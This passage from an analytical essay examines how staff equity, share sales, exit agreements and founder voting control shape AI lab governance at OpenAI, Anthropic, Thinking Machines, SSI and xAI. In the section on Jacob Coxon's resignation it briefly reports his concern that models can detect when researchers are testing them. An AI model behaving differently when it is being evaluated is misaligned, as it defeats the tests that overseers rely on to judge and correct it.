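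One signatory, Todor Markov, questioned Altman's integrity and accused him of misleading staff, including about the confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo and Carroll Wainwright also signed. Wainwright had said elsewhere that no one should trust OpenAI "when it promises to do the right thing later", as Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* (2025) reports. Any of the twelve who had signed the old exit agreement could speak this openly only because OpenAI had released them from it.

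The twelve were far fewer than the 747 people who signed the November 2023 letter, and they were not representative of the staff. Many employees may have joined for the products or the pay and cared little about the charity. But unlike most signatories of that letter, any of the twelve who still held units were arguing against their own financial interest, because the restructuring was set to remove the limit on returns from those units.

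The judge refused to accept the brief, ruling that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. Less than two weeks after the filing, the *Not for Private Gain* open letter made a similar case to OpenAI's board and the public. Fortune listed Lessig and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among its supporters. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the charity's control. The attorneys general probably mattered more than the former employees, who could not have gone to court to stop the restructuring as the attorneys general could. The former employees may have helped them by explaining publicly what OpenAI had promised its recruits.

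### Ordinary shares and a public offering

The recapitalisation of October 2025 kept the charity in control and replaced PPUs with ordinary shares that have no profit cap. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, and Microsoft received about 27%. Current and former employees and the other investors held the remaining 47%.

A hypothetical example shows what the end of the caps meant for staff. An employee has units worth $1 million, with a cap of ten times that amount, and thinks there is a 5% chance that their value will rise to $50 million. Under the cap, she would receive $10 million of that and the charity would receive the other $40 million, so the chance is worth $500,000 to her. Without the cap, she would receive the full $50 million, and the same chance is worth $2.5 million. She now has five times as much reason to want OpenAI to attempt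 something very risky and very profitable.

The foundation also now has an interest in the share price. OpenAI describes its structure as a public benefit corporation and "a controlling non-profit which owns equity" in it. The foundation needs that equity to pay for its charitable work. If it dismissed a chief executive whom investors admired, its shares would lose value and it would have less to give away, at least for a time. Its directors may still put the mission first, but doing so could now cost both the charity and the staff money.

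Employees couldn't use their ordinary shares to vote the board out, because the foundation appoints the directors, but the shares made it simpler to list the company on the stock market. According to 李, OpenAI confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026 without announcing a date. Сарычева said in an August report in Russian, *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*, that the listing might slip to 2027.

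A stock market listing would largely end OpenAI's control over who may sell its shares. After the lock-up (a period following an IPO when insiders may not sell), any holder could sell on the exchange without OpenAI's help, even a former employee who had criticised it for years. Staff would also see within minutes, from the share price, how investors viewed a leadership crisis. In November 2023 they had to guess from news reports whether their planned share sale would still go ahead.

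Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the IPO and the lock-up. Under the one-year cliff that applied to Aschenbrenner in 2024, he would have left with no shares. Ho publicly advised former colleagues who could sell in a tender offer to do so, because he thought the shares might lose half their value but were unlikely to double. This advice could have lowered the price of his own shares.

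### Whether wealth binds staff or frees them

Larger holdings might tie employees more closely to OpenAI's growth, since every setback would cost them more. But employees who had sold shares might feel freer to leave or to object. Both effects can apply to the same person, depending on how much of her wealth is in shares and how much is in cash.

| What she has | If she resigns | If she criticises the company |
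|---|---|---|
| Cash from a sale | She keeps it | She keeps it |
| Vested shares | She keeps them, but may need the company's help to sell before a listing | They may fall in value, or she may fear exclusion from a sale |
| Unvested shares | She loses them | She loses them if the company dismisses her |

An employee who sold $30 million of shares in October 2025 had little financial need to stay. Fortune reported in 2026 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million a year, only 5% of that sum. A colleague who joined a year before the sale could not sell any shares, because staff had to hold them for two years first, and she would lose most of her grant by resigning. Share sales therefore give the most freedom to long-serving staff. Newer employees, who greatly outnumber them, have more reason to stay and avoid trouble.

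There is some evidence that shares bind employees to the company's growth, though it isn't conclusive. In October 2025, OpenAI allowed staff to sell more than $10 billion of stock, and they sold about two-thirds of that. Ghaffary's source suggested that holders kept the rest because they were confident in the business. If so, many employees chose to keep their wealth tied to the share price when they could have reduced their risk. But they may also have wanted to delay a tax bill, and someone who expects the share price to rise can still care about safety.

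OpenAI's use of share sales also fits the view that they help to keep staff. Meta was then offering some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Ghaffary suggested that a sale could help OpenAI persuade staff to turn such offers down. Although the sales gave employees enough cash to leave, they probably encouraged people to stay because regular sales made OpenAI's shares easier to compare with Meta's, which anyone could sell on the stock market, and so made the next OpenAI grant worth waiting for.

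The timing of departures somewhat supports the opposite prediction. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's count that the number of staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16 by August 2024, six months after the Thrive sale closed. Cash from the sale may have made it easier for some of them to leave. But the sale came directly after the board crisis, and the superalignment team broke up soon afterwards, so people who had sold nothing also had reasons to leave. Kokotajlo said they were "individually giving up" and did not describe an organised protest.

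Several of the best-known critics gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, after four months there and two months before any of his shares would have vested. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. That equity may have made it easier for him to forgo the Anthropic shares, but he also risked lowering its value by saying that AI could kill everyone. Neither case suggests that people need a large payout before they will object.

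Selling shares also does not determine how employees use the freedom it gives them. Some of those who sold in October 2025 put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that set money aside for charity and give the donor a tax deduction. Some OpenAI staff joined the campaigns of 2026, but OpenAI has not published figures on whether those who had sold shares were more likely to sign or to resign.

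The clearest evidence of any effect on behaviour comes from the restrictions on selling. Most departing employees signed the exit agreement when OpenAI put their vested units at risk. Within two weeks of the releases in May 2024, several former employees signed the public "right to warn" letter on AI safety. The releases removed a specific penalty for criticism, but they do not fully explain the letter, because Kokotajlo had already spoken out and others may have been waiting for people to join them.

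Wealth makes employees' threats to resign more believable to a mission board, whichever side they take. Someone with $30 million in the bank can afford to resign over a weapons contract or over the dismissal of a popular chief executive. But if most of her remaining wealth is in OpenAI shares, she has a financial reason to care more about the dismissal. It is uncertain how much such calculations influence people from day to day. Ho worried about his own shares, which made up a huge part of his net worth, but he suspected that most of his former colleagues just went to work and tried not to think about theirs.

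## Staff ownership and dissent at Anthropic

Anthropic went public before OpenAI did. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic's staff now have the public share price and ready buyers that Ho lacked when he left OpenAI. The company also created voting shares for staff, but those shares do not elect any board members.

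### Grants, buybacks and the first day of trading

Anthropic equity begins to vest after six months, according to Axios, half the wait that applied to Aschenbrenner at OpenAI in 2024. Before the listing, staff depended on the company to arrange share sales. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, relays The Information's account of these sales. Anthropic first bought back shares in May 2025, when investors valued it at $58 billion, and arranged another sale early in 2026, after a funding round at $350 billion. Over five years, early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic together sold about $14 billion of shares, and OpenAI's employees accounted for more than $9 billion of that. Anthropic's holders therefore sold at most about $5 billion, and some of that probably went to investors.

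Employees still held far more than they had sold. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages nearly $44 million each, but it is a poor guide to what a typical employee owns. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the seven co-founders have about 240 million shares each. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. If the $232 billion includes the founders' shares, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. Recent hires probably have much less, because investors already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026.

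Anyone who sold in the first buyback missed most of the gain. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, some 25 times its May 2025 valuation, though the price of each share rose less because Anthropic had issued new shares. The larger gains of staff who held on may have encouraged their colleagues to do the same.

*'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reported that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. If everyone had sold the full amount, they would have raised about $23 billion and kept about $209 billion in Anthropic stock. By the next evening the price had risen to $88.91, 7% above the offer. Like OpenAI's staff in November 2023, Anthropic's staff in late 2026 therefore had large fortunes on paper and comparatively little cash, but Anthropic's employees could check the share price at any moment.

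### Donated and pledged shares

Anthropic has long encouraged its staff to give equity to charity. Its early job advertisements offered to match donated equity three to one, on up to half of an employee's grant. By 2024 it was advertising a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of the grant. If an employee with a $4 million grant donated the most Anthropic would match, the charity would receive $8 million under the early terms ($2 million from her and $6 million from Anthropic) and $2 million under the later terms ($1 million from each).

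The founders have gone further than either scheme required. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offer price, each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

People who plan to give their shares away can still care about the share price, because donors usually want their gifts to be large. How much a donor cares depends on *w*, the value she places on a dollar for her charity relative to a dollar for herself. If a founder has pledged 80% of her shares, a change in the share price matters to her as much as if she owned 0.2 + 0.8*w* of her shares outright and cared only about herself. She is a fifth as attached to the price as an ordinary owner if *w* is zero, and equally attached if *w* is one.

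Matching strengthens an employee's attachment as long as the company matches in shares. Under the early terms, the charity received four dollars for every dollar an employee gave, so her attachment was 0.5 + 2*w*.

| Holder | Charity's dollar worth nothing to her | Worth half as much as her own | Worth as much as her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Founder who pledged 80% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
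| Employee giving half, matched three to one | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Employee giving a quarter, matched one to one | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

An employee who gave half her grant under the early terms, and cared as much about her charity as about herself, had two and a half times as much reason to want a high share price as a colleague who gave nothing. Giving could easily strengthen a founder's reason to want a high price too, because another million dollars would make no difference to someone keeping $4 billion but could pay the staff of a small charity for a year.

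The calculation leaves out what the donor wants the money to achieve. Someone who plans to fund AI safety research would be unwise to protect a reckless chief executive in order to have more to give, because a safer company might do more for her cause than a larger donation. A donor who plans to fund malaria prevention has less reason to give up money for a safer company.

It also matters whether an employee has donated her shares or only pledged them. Once a charity has received and sold the shares, it loses nothing if the price falls. The founders could give early without losing control of the company, because their main voting power doesn't depend on how many shares they own. By Lichtenberg's account, a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the company. But anyone who expects the price to keep rising has a reason to wait, and an employee who has pledged shares still has a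 reason to protect their price until she gives them away.

The pledges are good evidence that the founders aren't trying to maximise their personal fortunes, but much weaker evidence that they would be indifferent to a fall in the valuation. A generous person may even feel more justified in defending the share price, because the money is meant for other people.

### Who elects the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is looser than that of a mission board, which need not consider shareholders' returns at all. The company relies on a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to protect its purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with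 which it applied to go public on 26 October, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested".

The filing divides the company's ordinary equity into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
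| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote fills three of the board's seven seats and the trust fills the other four, one of which requires an additional approval. The founders choose the three elected directors as long as they agree with one another. The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Employees who own Class A shares can therefore vote in board elections but generally can't change who is elected.

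The founders need the special share because their own stakes are small. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. With only one vote per share, outside investors could have outvoted all seven founders together.

The trust has five seats, one of them vacant at the time of the offering. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

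The trustees choose one another, as the members of OpenAI's old board did, but they are one step further from the company. According to the S-1, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence the company mainly through the directors they choose. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which relies on its OpenAI shares to fund its charitable work, the trust owns nothing that would lose value if it supported dismissing a popular chief executive.

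Class E is the unusual part for employees. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that staff shares would break ties on some corporate issues. After reading the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

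In the earlier *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous loops (2026) found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. loops presumed that the private agreement governing the trust gave a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust. Employees owned shares then too, but they had no separate vote as employees.

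Under the new arrangement, if the founders need the employees' votes to overrule the trust, the employees can protect it by refusing or let the founders overrule it by voting with them.

### If the trust's directors dismissed the chief executive

Anthropic's trust-elected directors could conclude that Amodei has misled them, as OpenAI's directors concluded about Altman, and dismiss him. Within two days, most of the 5,300 employees could sign a letter threatening to leave unless he returns.

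The directors would first need enough votes. The trust's four seats out of seven give its directors a majority only if all four are filled. In October 2026 it had elected three directors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The fourth seat was empty. The other directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. A vote of three against three would have failed, and the charter in force at the time also gave the chief executive the casting vote in a tie. The departure of three directors during 2023 made Altman's removal at OpenAI possible, but a single vacancy at Anthropic could make a removal impossible. The chief executive therefore has an interest in the trust filling its seats slowly.

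With a full board, the directors could fire Amodei as chief executive. He would probably keep his board seat, because the trust can remove only the directors it elects, and the founders' share controls the vote for his seat. He would therefore be entitled to attend when the board discussed his successor and the staff's letter. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, could remove both Altman and Brockman from the board on their own.

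Anthropic's employees could also ask the trustees to replace the four directors. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff had to persuade the directors to resign, because nobody else could remove them. The trustees might help the directors at first, because they could examine the evidence and, if it was good, tell the staff so. A former head of the Federal Reserve might also calm investors in a way that OpenAI's little-known outside directors could not. But the trustees would be under the same pressure as any board in this position, and with one trustee seat vacant, staff would need to persuade only three people to have a majority.

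Even if the trustees stood firm, the founders and employees could try to overrule them. The founders vote their special share by majority, so Amodei and his sister would need two of the other five. If the founders could not agree, the share's votes would generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favoured Amodei and 40% opposed him, the founders' votes would be split in the same proportion. Public investors, who have no say while the founders are united, would then in effect decide the matter. This rule covers general shareholder votes. Employees would vote their Class E shares separately on matters the charter reserves for them.

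A ballot would settle the dispute better than a threat to resign. Employees wouldn't have to bluff about leaving, and no rival would have to offer them jobs. The result would also be more informative than a letter people sign in front of their colleagues, particularly if the vote were secret. Shareholder votes at listed companies usually take weeks to arrange. A similar delay would give the directors time to present their evidence, whereas OpenAI's directors lasted five days and published almost nothing.

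But staff could still threaten to quit even if they had a ballot, and no class of shares could stop them. Such a threat from the whole workforce would be less believable than it was at OpenAI. In 2023 Microsoft would have needed about $25 billion to replace the equity of 770 people, by Lightcap's estimate. Almost no employer could afford to replace $232 billion of Anthropic equity. Google is the nearest equivalent to Microsoft, since it supplies Anthropic with computing power and owns about 13% of the company, but hiring away the staff would wreck its own investment, worth close to $200 billion. Rivals could afford to hire a few hundred leading researchers, however, and losing them might do most of the damage that losing the whole workforce would.

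Anthropic's directors would be in a much stronger financial position than OpenAI's board was in 2023. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that the company had $131 billion on hand before the offering. Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales, and that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. It could pay those bills without further investment. The directors could also offer about $23 billion for a tenth of the staff's shares, at the price before the dismissal, so that employees would not feel they had suddenly lost everything. OpenAI's board had no such reserves and depended on Microsoft for computing power.

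The money would eventually run out. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all of it for computing. Its suppliers' contracts govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. However, a supplier that admired Amodei would have the means to do so in a leadership crisis.

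The structure therefore protects the trust well against investors, and reasonably well against employees acting without the founders. It protects the trust much less if the chief executive, most of his co-founders and most of the staff oppose it together. Roughly the same alliance defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, although Sutskever initially sided with the board. At Anthropic, such an alliance could win by a lawful vote, and the result would be hard to call a capture of the company if the charter allowed it.

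The founders would do better to vote than to resign. Their special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust will run Anthropic after enough of them have left. If five founders resigned in protest against the trust, they could eventually give it power over the company.

This may never be tested. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its recent choices of directors fit that view. Directors who have run large companies may be better at dismissing a chief executive than OpenAI's were, and would probably find a successor first. They may also be slower to dismiss one over a disagreement about AI risk.

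### Exit terms and Jacob Coxon's resignation

The trust's directors would need to know what was going wrong inside the company, and staff could tell them if they felt free to speak. In the summer of 2024, soon after the uproar over OpenAI's exit agreements, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, alleged that Anthropic had also made some departing employees promise not to criticise it or reveal the promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum in July that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had begun removing the clauses in June because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce it against people who raised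 safety concerns.

The difference over equity matters because a person who refuses severance gives up money offered for her silence, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take pay that people had already earned. McCandlish was less convincing about secrecy. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but at least one former employee replied that his had expressly forbidden it. The promise not to enforce the clauses also covered only safety concerns, so it offered less reassurance to a former employee who wanted to criticise, say, the company's treatment of its staff.

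Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation in September 2026 in a post that drew more than 115 million views. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in its September newsletter that he had also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of failing to act responsibly.

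He was more measured about Anthropic in an interview with Axios. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing the models. He described sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pressing on. He was also troubled that models could now detect when researchers were testing them, which he called a daily fact of the work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, wrote that he had "publicly blasted" Anthropic's safety practices. This overstates the interview, in which he criticised the race and what it might lead Anthropic to do more than anything the company had already done.

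Coxon, who had left before any of his equity vested, said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His first shares would have vested in about November, the month the company went public, so he could soon have owned shares with a market price. His sacrifice was smaller than Kokotajlo's, because he had not yet earned the pay he gave up, but it still makes it hard to argue that he was speaking for profit. He also still held OpenAI shares, which might gain if customers or researchers left Anthropic, but he accused OpenAI as well, which someone trying to raise the value of those shares would be unlikely to do.

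Several colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns, Curi reported. They had more to lose than he did, since their shares were about to be listed and they could expect to keep working for the people they were embarrassing. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, though he judged the risk from current models to be low.

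Such a statement from a senior employee weeks before a public offering would be very unusual at most companies, but at Anthropic it was closer to the official position. The company had warned investors in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so employees who agreed with Coxon about the danger were not necessarily accusing their managers of anything. Saying that the board should delay a particular model or replace a particular executive would have required more courage from employees and more tolerance from the company.

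Axios printed no reply from Anthropic alongside the interview. The company came closest to answering in the filing seven weeks later. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators but told its new shareholders that it would slow the development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide effort. That left Coxon's main complaint, the pressure of a race, unresolved.

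## Founder control and staff departures at Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Anthropic's seven founders can outvote its other shareholders only when most of the seven agree, whereas Mira Murati can reportedly control Thinking Machines Lab without anyone else's agreement. She started the company in February 2025, after helping to build the case against Altman and then to bring him back. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman and then called for his return, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. Elon Musk, who later sued OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. All three labs have since lost co-founders, most of them to larger rivals or in the months around a merger.

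### Murati's deciding vote

In spring 2025 Murati was raising $2 billion from investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to documents that The Information described, the deal would give her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. With four other directors, for example, she would have five of the nine votes, and investors could not outvote her by adding more directors. Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, called this full veto power over decisions such as selling the company or firing executives. The formula would also let her pass measures that every other director opposed.

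Garfinkle (2025) reported in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* that the founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the votes of standard ones. At that ratio, a team with 1% of the shares would narrowly outvote the owners of the other 99%.

Thinking Machines declined to comment on the terms, which may change because the deal was still under negotiation. It is unclear what happens to a co-founder's special shares when the co-founder leaves. Many companies convert such shares into ordinary ones. If Thinking Machines does not, co-founders who now work for its competitors may still have a large say in its shareholder votes.

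Investors disagreed about the arrangement. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that it solved a real problem, since investors gain board seats with each funding round and can end up in control. That is a reasonable concern at a public benefit corporation like Thinking Machines. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a founder who wins every vote leaves the other directors with no real part in major decisions. Okike's objection is stronger when the founder's own conduct is in question. If Murati's directors concluded that she had misled them, as OpenAI's directors concluded about Altman, they could not dismiss her.

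*Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Murati reflected publicly on Altman's dismissal and argued that AI has too few structural checks. If the reported terms took effect, her company, Thinking Machines, has one fewer check than OpenAI had in 2023.

Another investor, Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures, said investors would accept such terms because they could expect their money back even if the company failed. A buyer such as Microsoft would probably pay a billion dollars or two just to hire the team. But that protection depends on the team staying together, and Murati's votes can't stop employees from leaving.

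### The departures to Meta and OpenAI

The Thinking Machines team stayed together at first. In summer 2025, Meta offered several of the company's researchers large pay packages, and all of them refused. Palazzolo's *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* recounts that Murati shared with her staff a flattering news report about Meta's failed recruiting effort.

In October Andrew Tulloch, one of the six co-founders of Thinking Machines, left for Meta. His package was reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years (The Next Web, 2026). That is three-quarters of what Thinking Machines had raised in its record first round, so the company could hardly have matched it in cash.

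Thinking Machines had its worst week in January 2026. At a staff meeting on Wednesday, January 14, Murati announced that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Before the meeting ended, co-founder Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz resigned by Slack message, which reportedly surprised her. OpenAI soon announced that it had hired all three. Two more researchers left on Thursday, and The Decoder reported that four of the five were going to OpenAI.

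The companies gave different accounts of Zoph's departure. Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns. Simo added that the hiring had been under way for several weeks. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, could not get on-the-record comment from Zoph or either company.

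A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. The researcher said some staff had also been frustrated by an unclear product plan, though the company had recently resolved the problem. Kahn and Goldman suggest that staff may also have left because young labs struggle to get enough computing power and their shares are a riskier form of pay. Google and Meta could offer stock that vested quickly and was easy to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing public offerings.

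Vesting also influenced the timing. By spring 2026 the earliest employees had passed their one-year cliff, as The American Bazaar noted, and could leave with some equity. The cliff had given every founding employee a reason to stay for the first year, but that reason expired for all of them at about the same time.

By May, 13 of the 42 founding members had left, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* (2026). Meta had hired seven of them, OpenAI five and xAI one.

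In July Lilian Weng, who had posted a count of the signatures on the November 2023 letter, became the fourth of the six original co-founders to leave. Only Murati and John Schulman, the chief scientist, remained. Weng wrote that stress had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically" and that she wanted more predictable work. OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was returning there. Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, describes Weng's guilt about resting while colleagues hurried to finish Inkling, the company's first open-weight model (one that outsiders can download and run).

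The January departures damaged the company, but it is hard to measure how much. In late 2025 it had been discussing a new funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, four times its previous valuation, and the departures put that in doubt. Kahn and Goldman's source suspected that Simo had hired prominent staff partly to disrupt the fundraising, but offered no evidence of her intentions.

Thinking Machines continued to operate and hire. Its new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, had spent 11 years at Meta and co-created PyTorch, software that most AI researchers use. *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* reviewed LinkedIn profiles in April and found that the lab had hired more researchers from Meta than from any other employer. Counting only departures therefore exaggerates the loss, though new recruits cannot immediately replace a team that had worked together since their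 time at OpenAI.

### Sutskever's refusal to sell

SSI is much more secretive. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, a former head of AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. CTech reported that by July 2025 SSI had raised more than $3 billion and reached a valuation of $32 billion without showing a product.

Meta tried to buy SSI that year, but Sutskever turned it down. Meta then hired SSI's chief executive, Gross. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever rejected Meta’s bid for his $32B startup* described this as acquiring the people instead of the company. Sutskever, however, wrote that Gross's time at SSI had been "winding down" before it ended on 29 June, and that the technical team would continue to report to Sutskever. He took over as chief executive, and Levy became president.

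SSI has not disclosed how many votes Sutskever has, who sits on its board or what equity its staff receive. When he refused Meta's bid, he may have had enough votes to block a sale, or the investors may have deferred to him because SSI would be worth little to a buyer if he left. Such deference would give him as much power in practice, but only as long as investors considered him irreplaceable.

Gross's exit seems to have left Sutskever with more authority, since he now held the top job as well as leading the research. SSI continued to raise money, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion by August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI gained access to the computing platform in July. That access may make researchers less likely to leave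 for lack of chips.

SSI's small staff may have more influence than one would guess from so secretive a company. One signature among 770 at OpenAI barely affected the outcome, but losing one researcher from a team of 20 could delay the whole project, so each person can bargain alone and in private. There is no public record of SSI's researchers pressing Sutskever on anything, though outsiders would probably never hear about it if they did.

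### xAI's co-founders and the SpaceX merger

Musk launched xAI with 11 co-founders, all of whom had left by the end of March 2026. Some left in 2024 and 2025, but departures sped up after Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Tony Wu announced his exit on 10 February and Jimmy Ba resigned within a day, reportedly amid tension over demands to improve the models (The Next Web, 2026). Ross Nordeen, often described as Musk's right-hand man in daily operations, was the last to leave.

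None of this seems to have been a protest. Wu and Ba both wrote warmly about their time at the company, and Ba thanked Musk, as Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, reported. (People who hold shares in a company and may want to work with its owner again have reason to be polite, so the notes are weak evidence of what they thought.)

Musk responded by writing in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. Fortune (2026) reported that the loss of talent had stalled the company's biggest AI project. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok, xAI's main model, also left after the merger. That figure includes layoffs and firings as well as resignations, so it partly reflects Musk's power over the staff rather than the staff's power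 over him.

SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in its own stock. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. It is not clear how SpaceX treated employees' unvested equity, which matters to those deciding whether to stay.

The merger's effect on vested shares is easier to work out. Suppose an xAI engineer owned shares worth $1 million, and the lab lost half its value after half the research staff left. Before the merger, she would have lost $500,000. Afterwards, xAI's loss of $125 billion would be a tenth of the combined company's value, so she would lose only $100,000. She therefore has less reason to fear her colleagues' departure or to join them in a campaign to save the lab. Musk also has less to fear from a mass resignation, because he would still have a rocket business.

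### Threats that make a demand and departures that do not

A founder's votes protect her less than they seem to, because her staff can still leave. OpenAI's directors also had the legal right to ignore their staff, but they risked losing nearly all of them. Murati would face the same risk if nearly everyone at Thinking Machines threatened to leave, and she would have more of her own money at stake than OpenAI's outside directors did.

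The main difference from OpenAI is that Murati alone would decide whether to give way, because no director could split her majority by changing sides, as Sutskever split OpenAI's board. She might well change a policy to keep her researchers, but she would be much less likely to agree to her own removal. Founder control therefore weakens the staff's power over who runs the company much more than their power over its policies.

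The staff of these three labs have mostly used neither their equity nor the threat of mass resignation to check their founders. They left one at a time or in small groups and, as far as anyone has reported, made no demands first. Employees who threaten to resign can offer to stay if the founder meets their demands. When they leave without making any, even a founder who wanted to respond would struggle to know what to change, because the reasons for leaving are often mixed. Thinking Machines' co-founders, for example, left for some combination of pay, health, product direction and a disputed firing.

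Staff lose influence by leaving separately. In a hypothetical case, 20 researchers object to a founder's plan to sell a product they consider unsafe. Cancelling it would cost her $200 million, and each resignation would cost her $30 million. If all 20 threaten to leave together, she stands to lose $600 million and should cancel. If they resign one by one without explanation, no single departure costs enough to change her mind. She might eventually recognise the pattern, but after 14 resignations she has already lost $420 million. Losing the other six would cost her $180 million, so going ahead is still cheaper than cancelling.

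Uncoordinated departures can thus badly harm a company while hardly affecting its decisions. They may also make later opposition harder. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which leaves those who stay without their best advocates. If the researchers most worried about safety leave first, the founder faces less argument from the rest.

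Rivals have good reason to encourage this. Meta and OpenAI approached people at Thinking Machines individually or in small groups, with different sums and different jobs, whereas Microsoft in 2023 offered jobs to a whole company. A researcher with a private offer gains little by telling colleagues about it. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went to the same employer at the same time, so they may well have coordinated their move, but there is no sign that they used it to win a concession from Murati.

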